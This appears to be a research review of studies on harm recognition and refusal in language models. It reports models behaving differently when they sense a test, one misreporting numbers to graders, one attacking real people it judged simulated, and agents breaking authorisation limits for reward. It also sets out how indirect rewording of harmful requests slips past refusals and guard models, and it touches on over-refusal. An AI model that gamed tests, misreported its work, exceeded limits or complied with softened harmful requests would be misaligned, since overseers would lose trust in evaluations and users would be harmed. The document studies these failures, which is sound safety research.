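Checking the judge by hand is sensible, but the check can also go wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming test runs of Claude Fable 5.2 that the graders had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so plausible that the graders seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code and that the graders were right.

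### When models notice the test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently than it would with an ordinary user. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, that evaluators were reading it.

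A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, a distinction that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws in criticising Anthropic's published results. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the company gave little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

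This is a particular problem for measuring growth, because test awareness can change between model generations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported a finding by the lab Neo Research that test awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could detect evaluations.

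A small experiment by peralice suggests how much this could matter. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.1 took a shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, an improvement of 23 percentage points. Starting the prompt with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour changed the rates to 53% and 7%, which doubled the apparent improvement to 46 points. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than refusal.

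*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests for agents with similar decisions in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. The correct purpose and an incorrect purpose shifted success rates in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. A poor score that looks like a failure of gating may therefore partly reflect a failure to infer what the test was for.

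Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use is one way to estimate the distortion, and OpenAI has started to track the difference. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

Belief in a simulation can also accompany serious misconduct. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.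 The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

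## Understanding a request and recognising that it is harmful

Larger models are generally better at working out what people imply. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 16 sets of questions about implied meaning and 22 about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Models with more than 32 billion parameters did best, followed by those with 8 to 32 billion, then smaller ones. Theory-of-mind scores correlated with implied-meaning scores (0.68) and predicted them better than scores on general language tests did, which suggests that the stronger models were not simply better at grammar.

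Some language models already understand some kinds of indirect replies almost as well as people do. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) used short dialogues in which the second speaker responds indirectly. When the response was in words, a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters picked the intended meaning 96% of the time, compared with 99% for people. Model size mattered more when the response was a silence, an emoji or a gesture. Qwen2.5 scored 47% with 7 billion parameters and 76% with 72 billion, though the 14-billion version scored only 31%. People scored 91%. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all", and found that Google's Flan-T5 models generally improved with size while Qwen models did not.

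Progress from one release to the next is less even. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had older models classify 30 messages as seeking information, seeking guidance or expressing a feeling. GPT-3.5 agreed with the most common human reading on 10 messages, GPT-4 on 22 and GPT-4o on 26. Harder tests show slower gains. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o on group chats about where to eat. GPT-5 was better at listing the restaurants people mentioned, but only slightly better at inferring what they privately wanted (0.38 out of 1, against 0.37). On a test of unstated needs in *PASK* (2026), scores ranged from 18.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 83.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5 Nano beat the larger GPT-5 Mini. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) used planning problems in which a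 person leaves some goals unsaid. Gemma-4-26B recovered 30% to 49% of those goals, depending on the type of problem.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks in which following the user's words literally would miss something the user expects. It scored unstated goals and unstated risks separately. GPT-4.1 fully succeeded on 18.5% of the tasks, GPT-5 on 44.9%, GPT-5.1 on 20.5% and GPT-5.2 on 33.7%, so progress was clearly uneven. The absolute scores mean little, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed. The ranking also depended on the kind of task. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4.5 at inferring unstated goals (46% to 30%), while Claude Opus 4.5 did better at avoiding irreversible harm (50% to 36%). Chance could explain some of this difference, since there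 were only 70 tasks on unstated goals and 56 on irreversible harm.

The premise that intent inference improves with capability is therefore generally true, with many exceptions. It is also ambiguous, because people use "understanding" to mean both intent inference and harm recognition. Ana's assistant could work out exactly which four meetings she wants removed without recognising that they are Ben's.

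### The same requests in softer wording

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied how openly a request states its aim without changing what it asks for. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each existed in three versions. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the request stayed the same in 97 of them, and the other in all 100. They were less consistent in telling direct from blunt versions, so the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is more reliable.

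Gemma-4-31B received every version of each request eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Qwen3-32B answered 27 blunt, 114 direct and 482 indirect requests.

Gemma answered only 60 of the requests in their original benchmark wording. Only 14 of those originals were indirect, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks would barely test indirect wording, which Gemma handled worst.

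Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request, to check whether the softer requests were simply milder ones that a model could reasonably answer. Gemma had refused 344 requests every time in blunt form but answered them in some softer form. For 297 of these (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who judged 200 of the answers, without being told about the rewording, rated nearly all of them harmful. The answers contained usable harmful help whoever was asking, although some drop in suspicion is reasonable because an indirect request is weaker evidence that the person means harm.

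### Failed recognition or a failed gate

Gemma evidently understood the indirect requests, because its answers provided what was requested in the originals. Either it recognised the harm and complied anyway, which would be a failure of gating, or it did not recognise the harm, so the gate was never triggered.

To tell these apart, Karne examined Gemma's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a request. The method builds on earlier evidence that models encode harm and refusal separately. It compares the activity with averages for 100 known harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and the closer the activity is to the harmful average, the higher the "harm reading". A similar reading tracks refusal. If only the gate had failed, the harm reading should have stayed high while the refusal reading fell. Instead, both fell between the blunt version of the 344 requests and the softest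 version that Gemma answered, the harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations and the refusal reading by 5.7, with standard deviations calculated from 10,000 ordinary prompts.

Karne's figures allow a rough split between failures of harm recognition and failures of gating. Suppose that Gemma recognises harm whenever the reading is above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary prompts exceed. Of the 340 indirect requests it answered, the 76% below that threshold would then be failures of recognition, and the 24% above it would be failures of gating. With a looser threshold, which 10% of ordinary prompts exceed, the split is even.

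The reading is an imperfect measure. Gemma refused about a hundred indirect requests whose readings were below the stricter line, so it must also have used something the reading doesn't capture. If the known harmful prompts were mostly blunt, the reading may partly measure bluntness. Karne also switched off the reasoning Gemma can write before it answers, and that reasoning might have helped it notice the harm. Still, the same kind of failure could explain why gpt-oss-120b responded safely less often when it had to infer a harmful aim than when the text stated it.

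### Guard models miss the same requests

A guard model adds protection only if it catches requests that the main model would answer. Karne set four of them so that each flagged 1% of ordinary prompts:

| Guard model | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Missed, of the 344 that softer wording got answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 245 |
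| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 153 |

All four guards flagged requests most often when the wording was blunt, which is when Gemma was most likely to refuse without them. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 4% of those Gemma answered. Three detectors that read Gemma's internal activity missed 259 to 270 of the 344. Pairing two checks, so that a request was flagged if either one flagged it, barely helped. With false alarms held to 1% overall, no pair beat the best single guard.

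An experiment on Qwen3Guard gives causal evidence that bluntness itself affects the guard's verdict. Karne calculated the average difference in the guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt versions of requests, then added it while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100% without any change to the text. A difference calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

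Retraining removed most of the problem. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests in all three wordings and tested it on the other 197. Among the indirect requests that Gemma answered, its catch rate rose from 24% to 98%. But the guard had also learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data cut these false alarms to about 1% but lowered the catch rate to 89%. On 24 other sets of harmful prompts, the average catch rate rose from 44% to 55%.

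After retraining, the guard wrongly flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contained an alarming word, up from 0.4%. A common remedy, training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, lowered this rate by only about one percentage point and eliminated the gain on the other prompt sets. Using matched harmless prompts and penalising the guard for changing its classifications of them roughly halved the false alarms while keeping most of the gain.

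The guard learned to recognise harm in indirect wording from only a few hundred requests, so its original failure was not due to an inability to understand such wording. This fits the account of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers fewer forms of request than the model can understand. However, Karne retrained only guard models, and the same training might work less well on a model that also has to be helpful.

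### Dangers that nobody states

Karne's requests have a harmful aim, even if it is only implied. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 455 pairs of an image and an innocent-sounding question, where acting on the answer in the scene shown would be dangerous. The user need not intend any harm. Ana's request is similar, since nothing in her message is objectionable but the deletions would harm other people.

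GPT-5.1 failed to identify the danger in 34.5% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro in 29.7%. When the researchers rewrote the questions to state a malicious aim, these rates fell to 1.5% and 3.5%. This comparison is less controlled than Karne's, because adding a malicious aim changes the request. In a more informative test, the researchers kept the original questions but gave the models a written safety policy for the relevant category. GPT-5.1 then missed 7.7% of the dangers and Gemini 3 Pro 9.2%. The models could often identify the danger once told what kind to look for.

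Wen and colleagues selected questions that leading models had got wrong, so these rates don't estimate how often models miss dangers in ordinary use. Among Qwen3-VL models, size helped a little. The miss rate was 67.5% with 4 billion parameters, 52.5% with 8 billion and 51.0% with 32 billion. The type of training mattered far more. Preference tuning on two existing safety datasets raised the smallest model's miss rate to 69% with one and 79% with the other. Rewarding the same model for responding as it would if shown the policy cut the rate to 5.7%, though some of the training examples came from the same process as the test questions, which may have exaggerated the improvement.

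### When better understanding protects

If a model has to understand what someone wants before it can object, better understanding should make it safer. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report evidence in *SafeRBench* that seems to support this. They gave 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, and used GPT-4o to label the steps in each chain. Models with more "intention awareness" gave less risky answers, with a correlation of about −0.95.

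But intention awareness in this study is closer to harm recognition than to intent inference. A model gets credit when its chain of thought states an inference or suspicion about the user's purpose and then turns to a safe alternative. A model that inferred a harmful aim and then helped would get no credit. Because the score requires a turn towards safety, part of the correlation follows from how the score is defined. Qwen3-1.7B scored 61 out of 100, while the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 46. The smaller model probably scored higher because its training made it more likely to express suspicion, not because it understands people better.

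A correlation across models also cannot show that awareness causes safer answers. Safety training may make a model both voice suspicion more often and answer more safely, even if the suspicion doesn't cause the safer answers. Averages don't show whether a model complies with the particular requests it understands. Karne's experiment avoids both problems by giving the same model the same request in different words. It shows that wording affects compliance, and the internal readings suggest that it does so by changing whether the model recognises the harm.

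The safety-policy results in *OOD-MMSafe* support the protective view more strongly than the correlation does. With a policy in place, GPT-5.1 identified more dangers, and the share of its answers that scored zero for safety fell from 37.8% to 7.5%. However, the policy specified what counts as dangerous and did not improve the model's understanding of what users want. There is good evidence that recognising harm makes models safer, but much less evidence that inferring intent does so on its own.

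Size complicates the protective view further. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3 models became safer as they grew, until the largest one reversed the trend (all scores are out of 100):

| Qwen3 model | Intention awareness | Risk of answers | How executable the answers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 41 | 65 | 60 |
| 4 billion | 86 | 11 | 27 |
| 14 billion | 91 | 6 | 25 |
| 32 billion | 88 | 4 | 14 |
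| 235 billion | 71 | 21 | 51 |

They attribute the reversal to an "always-help" tendency, in which the largest model treated harmful requests as though they had a legitimate purpose. If so, this is another case of a model failing to recognise harm in requests it presumably understood well. But it is only one model, and differences in its training may matter more than its size. The DeepSeek-R1 models showed no such reversal. From 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, their awareness rose from 29 to 67 and the risk of their answers fell from 68 to 23.

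Even when models recognise that a request is harmful, they may still comply. Models often detected harmful intent in requests about cybersecurity and privacy, yet their answers to these requests were the most executable. Gao and colleagues conclude that a bias towards helping overrode what the models had recognised, which would be a failure of gating. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the executability score does not account for ethics, so practical advice on defending a network could score as highly as advice on attacking one. The larger Gemma 3 model provides a clearer example, as it opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content.

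## Why refusal may carry over to new situations less well than understanding does

Researchers have proposed several reasons why gating might improve more slowly than understanding. Nearly all of a model's training text helps it learn to interpret requests, but it learns to refuse mainly from a small set of examples. Safety training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. Doing a task safely may also be harder to learn from examples than just doing it. Each explanation has some experimental support and some contrary results.

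### The range of safety data

A model may understand kinds of request that its safety examples never covered, a risk called mismatched generalisation. Safety examples were only a tiny part of Olmo 3's training.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, found gaps that fit this account. Models from several developers protected the same demographic groups less than others. The researchers suspect that safety datasets concentrate on the most publicly prominent kinds of abuse and contain too few examples of others, such as language targeting disabled people, but they could not check this from the models' behaviour alone. They also found that refusal behaviour was stable within model families across sizes and generations, which they attribute to post-training. If so, a larger model may well have the same gaps as a smaller one in its family.

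Languages allow a more direct test, because researchers can leave some of them out of safety training. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), models received safety training only in languages with plentiful text. On a multilingual version of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful responses to 1.16% of them. Qwen3-8B did so for 5.88%, and for 23.39% on a second multilingual set. The narrow safety data therefore limited Gemma much less than Qwen.

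However, Gemma's low rate may partly be a floor effect. *AfriGuard* warns that multilingual safety and language proficiency are intertwined, so evaluators may overestimate how well a model refuses. It also found that specialised guard models were worse than general-purpose models at classifying safety in African languages. Broad training apparently helps models recognise harm too, so the contrast between the two kinds of data is less stark.

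The number of safety examples is also a poor guide to their effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on statements of refusal, on the reasons for refusing, and on both together. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer legitimate requests, and this remained true as the researchers raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048. Karne's guard model needed little retraining to start catching indirect requests. A few hundred examples can fill a gap the developer knows about, but finding every gap in advance is much harder.

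One response is to address safety in pretraining as well as post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. It cites theoretical work suggesting that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining during further training, more readily when the alignment dataset was small.

### Base models that already refuse

Pretraining text contains people declining to do things, and base models pick up some of this, whereas the argument from data breadth assumes that pretraining teaches understanding and safety training teaches refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of them on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models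 were not refusing at random.

Chatbot text in the training data may have contaminated this result. Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, are base models only in a loose sense. Developers trained both after the release of ChatGPT, whose refusals had by then spread across the internet. Commenters on the essay added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen's next generation had used synthetic text and instruction data in pretraining. They suspected the same of Qwen 1.5.

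The third model, LLaMA 1, is better evidence because its web text dates from before ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, though in short, blunt statements rather than the long moral explanations its chat version gives. A comment under the essay reports a refusal rate of 13% for Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. One commenter suggested that the models refused because the prompts labelled the speaker as an assistant, and assistants in ordinary text often turn down harmful instructions. A base model asked to continue the words of a henchman would probably refuse less often.

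Some of these refusals were probably not gating, because the researchers counted replies that began with common refusal phrases, and LLaMA 1 sometimes claimed that it did not understand or could not do the task. Such replies became common when the researchers strengthened refusal by altering the model's internal activity. Still, chat training does not have to build refusal from nothing. In Qwen and Gemma it seemed to reinforce an existing mechanism, while in LLaMA 1 it seemed to add something new. This weakens the claim that refusal rests only on a small dataset, although a base model that refuses half of all harmful requests is still poorly gated.

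### Safety training and the first words of an answer

A different explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the versions trained to refuse. They measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. On these requests, Llama 2's chat model began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

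A model can look safe this way because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Suppose a base model gives a harmful opening 80% of the time and, when it does, continues harmfully 90% of the time, for an overall rate of 72%. If training cuts harmful openings to 1% but leaves the continuation rate at 90%, the overall rate falls to 0.9%. An ordinary test would show a large improvement, although the model has learned almost nothing about stopping once it has begun a harmful response.

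Pretraining makes this shortcut easy. Qi and colleagues found that even base models mostly gave safe answers when their replies began with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one.

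Ordinary training data also does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a half-finished harmful answer for the reward to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. Training adjusts a model most where its predictions are poor. After "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, so training on the later words changes it little. If the model gives each later word a probability above 1 − *ε*, the training signal from that word has an upper limit proportional to √(2*ε*), which is small when the model is nearly certain. But in the two Llama models they measured,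 the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the limit is too loose to rule out a strong training signal, so the theorem describes an ideal case that real models only partly resemble. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early words receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction.

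The 2024 findings describe Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. Developers can train refusal to extend further into an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 256 extra examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the model continued it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases before this training and in 3% to 5% afterwards. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

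Newer models still have this problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss refused almost every harmful request at the start of an answer, but under 10% once a harmful answer was under way. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate also dropped below 25%, though further into the answer. A version of Gemma 2 with deeper safety training refused in roughly half of cases even 500 tokens into a harmful answer, where the ordinary version almost never did. The researchers conclude that such training delays the failure but does not prevent it. When asked, models often say that what they have just written is harmful, so the weakness seems to be in gating more than in harm recognition.

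Another approach has the model assess a request before it answers. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the effect of safety training was spread across the written assessment and peaked near the decision. The model made a more considered decision, but the training again had little effect on the text that followed. Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* quotes Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, as saying that deeper safety training is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

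Depth matters most when harm becomes apparent only partway through a task. Ana's assistant may reasonably start sorting out Ben's week and only later discover that the next step would cancel other people's meetings. If it was trained mainly to refuse at the start, it may be poorly prepared to stop at that point. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments tested written answers to plainly harmful requests. They also compared training methods more than successive levels of capability, so they give a reason for a level gap but little evidence of a growth gap.

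### Why a safe method may be harder to learn

More safety data and deeper training might not be enough if safety is intrinsically harder to learn. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can be. A slight change in a task may change the best way to do it only slightly but change the best safe way a lot. An agent trained on a limited set of tasks will then make larger errors on new ones when it has to do them safely.

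They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{a \neq b} \frac{\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert}{\lVert a - b \rVert}$$

Suppose a drone must fly to a target 10 metres ahead, either 0.1 metres left of centre or 0.1 metres right. If it flies straight, switching from the left target to the right one moves the midpoint of its path by 0.1 metres, half as far as the target moved. Now put an obstacle two metres wide in the middle, so that the drone has to pass it on the left for one target and on the right for the other. The same switch now moves the midpoint by at least two metres, ten times as far as the target moved. A student that has seen only the left-hand target can guess the right-hand path fairly well when there is no obstacle, but will hit the obstacle when there is one.

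### The theorem for linear control

Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for linear control, a standard branch of engineering mathematics. A system has a state $x_t$, such as a position and speed, which changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. The task is a matrix *Q*, which sets how heavily each deviation from zero counts, while a fixed matrix *R* sets the cost of acting. For each task there is a best controller, a matrix *K*(*Q*) that turns the current state into an action. The "unsafe" controller does best on average under random disturbances. The "safe" one does best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. The theorem compares how sharply the two controllers change as the task changes:

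$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,\left(2 + 4\lVert B\rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1}\rVert\right)} \cdot \text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here ‖*A*‖ is the most that *A* can stretch a vector, and likewise for the other matrices. The number *α*, which is at most 1, measures how closely the strongest effects of *A*, *B* and *R*⁻¹ line up in one direction. The proof needs three conditions:

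- ‖*A*‖ is below a threshold smaller than 1, so the system settles quickly when left alone.
- *A*, *B* and *D* are symmetric, and they and *R* give the same result in whatever order they are multiplied. This splits the problem into separate one-dimensional ones.
- In at least one direction where the effects line up best, neither *A* nor *D* is zero.

Even then, the result does not always support the paper's conclusion. With ‖*B*‖ = 0.5, ‖*R*⁻¹‖ = 1 and *α* = 0.9, which the paper uses in a simulation, the fraction is 0.243/‖*A*‖. If ‖*A*‖ is 0.05, the safe controller changes at least 4.9 times as sharply as the unsafe one. If ‖*A*‖ is 0.3, the fraction is 0.81, and the theorem does not guarantee that the safe controller changes more sharply. In simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, including in random systems that did not meet the conditions.

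The ratio can be arbitrarily large, but only as ‖*A*‖ approaches zero. The upper bound on the unsafe controller's constant then also approaches zero, while the lower bound on the safe controller's constant stays fixed. A very large ratio can therefore mean that the ordinary task has become trivially easy to generalise, while the safe task is no harder than before.

### Experiments with safe and unsafe teachers

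Slutzky and colleagues also trained students to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then tested them on new tasks. One experiment used the linear systems from the theorem. Another used a simulated four-rotor drone, and the students learned from flights to 30 target positions and were tested on 10 others. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another learned to cope with pushes of up to a fifth of the drone's weight.

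The third experiment used a small language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, to imitate GPT-5.2 as it created and updated customer records in a web application. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had seven rules to follow, such as warning the user before it saved personal information or entered a phone number with the wrong number of digits. Llama trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on six new ones.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
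|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoiding forbidden cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, coping with pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, relative to the size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. For customer records, it is the share of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. In every setting, students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teachers much less well.

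These errors measure how far the student's actions differ from the teacher's, and a different action need not be unsafe. An error of 194 for the quadcopter is about 2% of the squared size of the teacher's action, and we can't tell from it whether the drone would have crashed. In the customer-records experiment, the safe teacher also wrote warnings to the user. A student that gave the right warning in different words would still have been marked as making an error, which could explain part of the gap. The student also never saw the seven rules and had to infer them from the teacher's behaviour.

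### How far this bears on refusal

Linear control has no requests, harmful aims or refusals, so the theorem proves nothing about language models. The idea of a sharp boundary may still carry over. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to clear Tuesday in her own calendar, which it can safely do. If she then asks it to clear Tuesday in Ben's calendar, the tool calls are nearly the same, but the safe response is to ask Ben instead of deleting anything. A student trained only on the first kind of request would have learned most of what it needs to carry out the second, but not that it should stop.

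Some safe policies are easy to learn, though. An assistant that refused everything would have a Lipschitz constant of zero, since its response would never change. The difficulty comes from refusing the right requests while helping with the rest, and a developer can avoid some of it by accepting more over-refusal.

The sharpness of a boundary also depends on how a model represents the task. If calendar ownership is a minor detail in the representation, Ana's two requests are close together and the response has to change abruptly between them. If ownership is prominent, the requests are far apart and the change is easier to learn. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between tasks and safe behaviour. The theorem does not rule out the possibility that more capable models develop these on their own, which would make safety easier to learn as understanding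 improved.

### Respect for authorisation that carried over

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) found that a model could learn to respect limits and then apply them in situations it had not trained on. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B in simulated workflows that stated what the agent was authorised to do but let it do more. In one, the agent had to complete computing jobs within a limit on requests to an outside service. Shen designed the tasks so that breaking the rules could earn more reward than any way of following them. One version of the model was rewarded only for its work, while another also lost a point if it broke a rule during the task.

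Shen then counted violations that earned more than any permitted strategy could have earned:

| Test | Attempts per model | Before this training | Rewarded for work only | Penalised for violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computing tasks, with different allowances and wordings | 288 | 10 | 135 | 1 |
| New rule giving each account its own allowance | 96 | 15 | 75 | 3 |
| Allocating a budget, after training only on repairing and certifying work | 62 | 20 | 28 | 17 |

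When the first set of tasks allowed more requests, the penalised model used the extra permission in 94 of 96 attempts, up from 52 before training, so the penalty had not just made it more cautious. The model rewarded only for work also did so in 94. The separate allowances are a particularly good test of carry-over because the penalised model had trained only on a single shared limit. It still broke the new rule in 15 of 96 attempts, counting violations that gained it nothing, down from 33 before training.

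Respect for limits carried over less reliably to different kinds of work. In the budget test, the penalised model committed slightly fewer profitable violations than the original model, but both broke some rule in 39 of 62 attempts. Results were better when a model trained on resource limits had to keep evidence and approvals up to date before releasing work. It completed 89% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 67% for the original model and 53% for the model rewarded only for work. When the tasks also involved changing permissions, the figures were 56%, 42% and 45%, respectively.

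Shen's results and Slutzky's conflict less than they seem to. Shen's model read the applicable rules in every task and learned from the consequences of its own actions, while Slutzky's student model had to infer unstated rules by imitation. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only imitation. Poor generalisation may therefore depend a good deal on the teaching method. But both experiments used small language models and explicit workplace rules, and neither tested refusals of harmful requests.

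Shen's experiment also shows how a growth gap could arise within a single model. In one set of computing tasks, training for work alone raised the amount of authorised work completed from 0.83 to nearly 1, where 1 means all of it. It also raised the share of attempts with a violation from 27% to 75% when the allowance was tighter. With the penalty, authorised work still rose to 0.97, and violations fell to 8%.

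## How harm recognition and refusal are represented inside a model

A model's answer to a harmful request rarely shows whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and complied anyway. Researchers have therefore looked inside open-weight models for separate traces of harm recognition and refusal. They have found both, but it is much harder to show that a model uses all the information researchers can read from its internals.

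### Directions in a model's activity

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list contains thousands of numbers, so it defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, and the further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting one average from another. Suppose that a model had only two activations per request. Two harmful requests produce (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5), and two harmless ones produce (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.8, 0.6). The reading for any request with activations (*x*, *y*) is then

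$$\text{reading} = 0.8x + 0.6y$$

The harmful requests score 6.8 and 7.2, and the harmless ones 1.8 and 2.2. A new request at (6, 1) scores 5.4, which is closer to the harmful average of 7 than to the harmless average of 2.

So far this is only a correlation. To test for cause, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. Adding (4, 3) to the harmless request at (2, 1) moves it to (6, 4), where one of the harmful requests was. If the model then refuses the harmless request, something in that shift affects refusal.

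### One refusal direction, then several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate directions for each model, and in every model they found one that controlled refusal. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and cancelling it made them refuse harmful ones much less often. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

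The method that produced the yoga reply doesn't show whether the direction represents harm, refusal or a mixture, because the two sets of instructions differed both in harmfulness and in whether the models refused them. The change may have made Gemma treat yoga as dangerous, or it may only have made Gemma start refusing and then give the sort of reason that usually follows a refusal.

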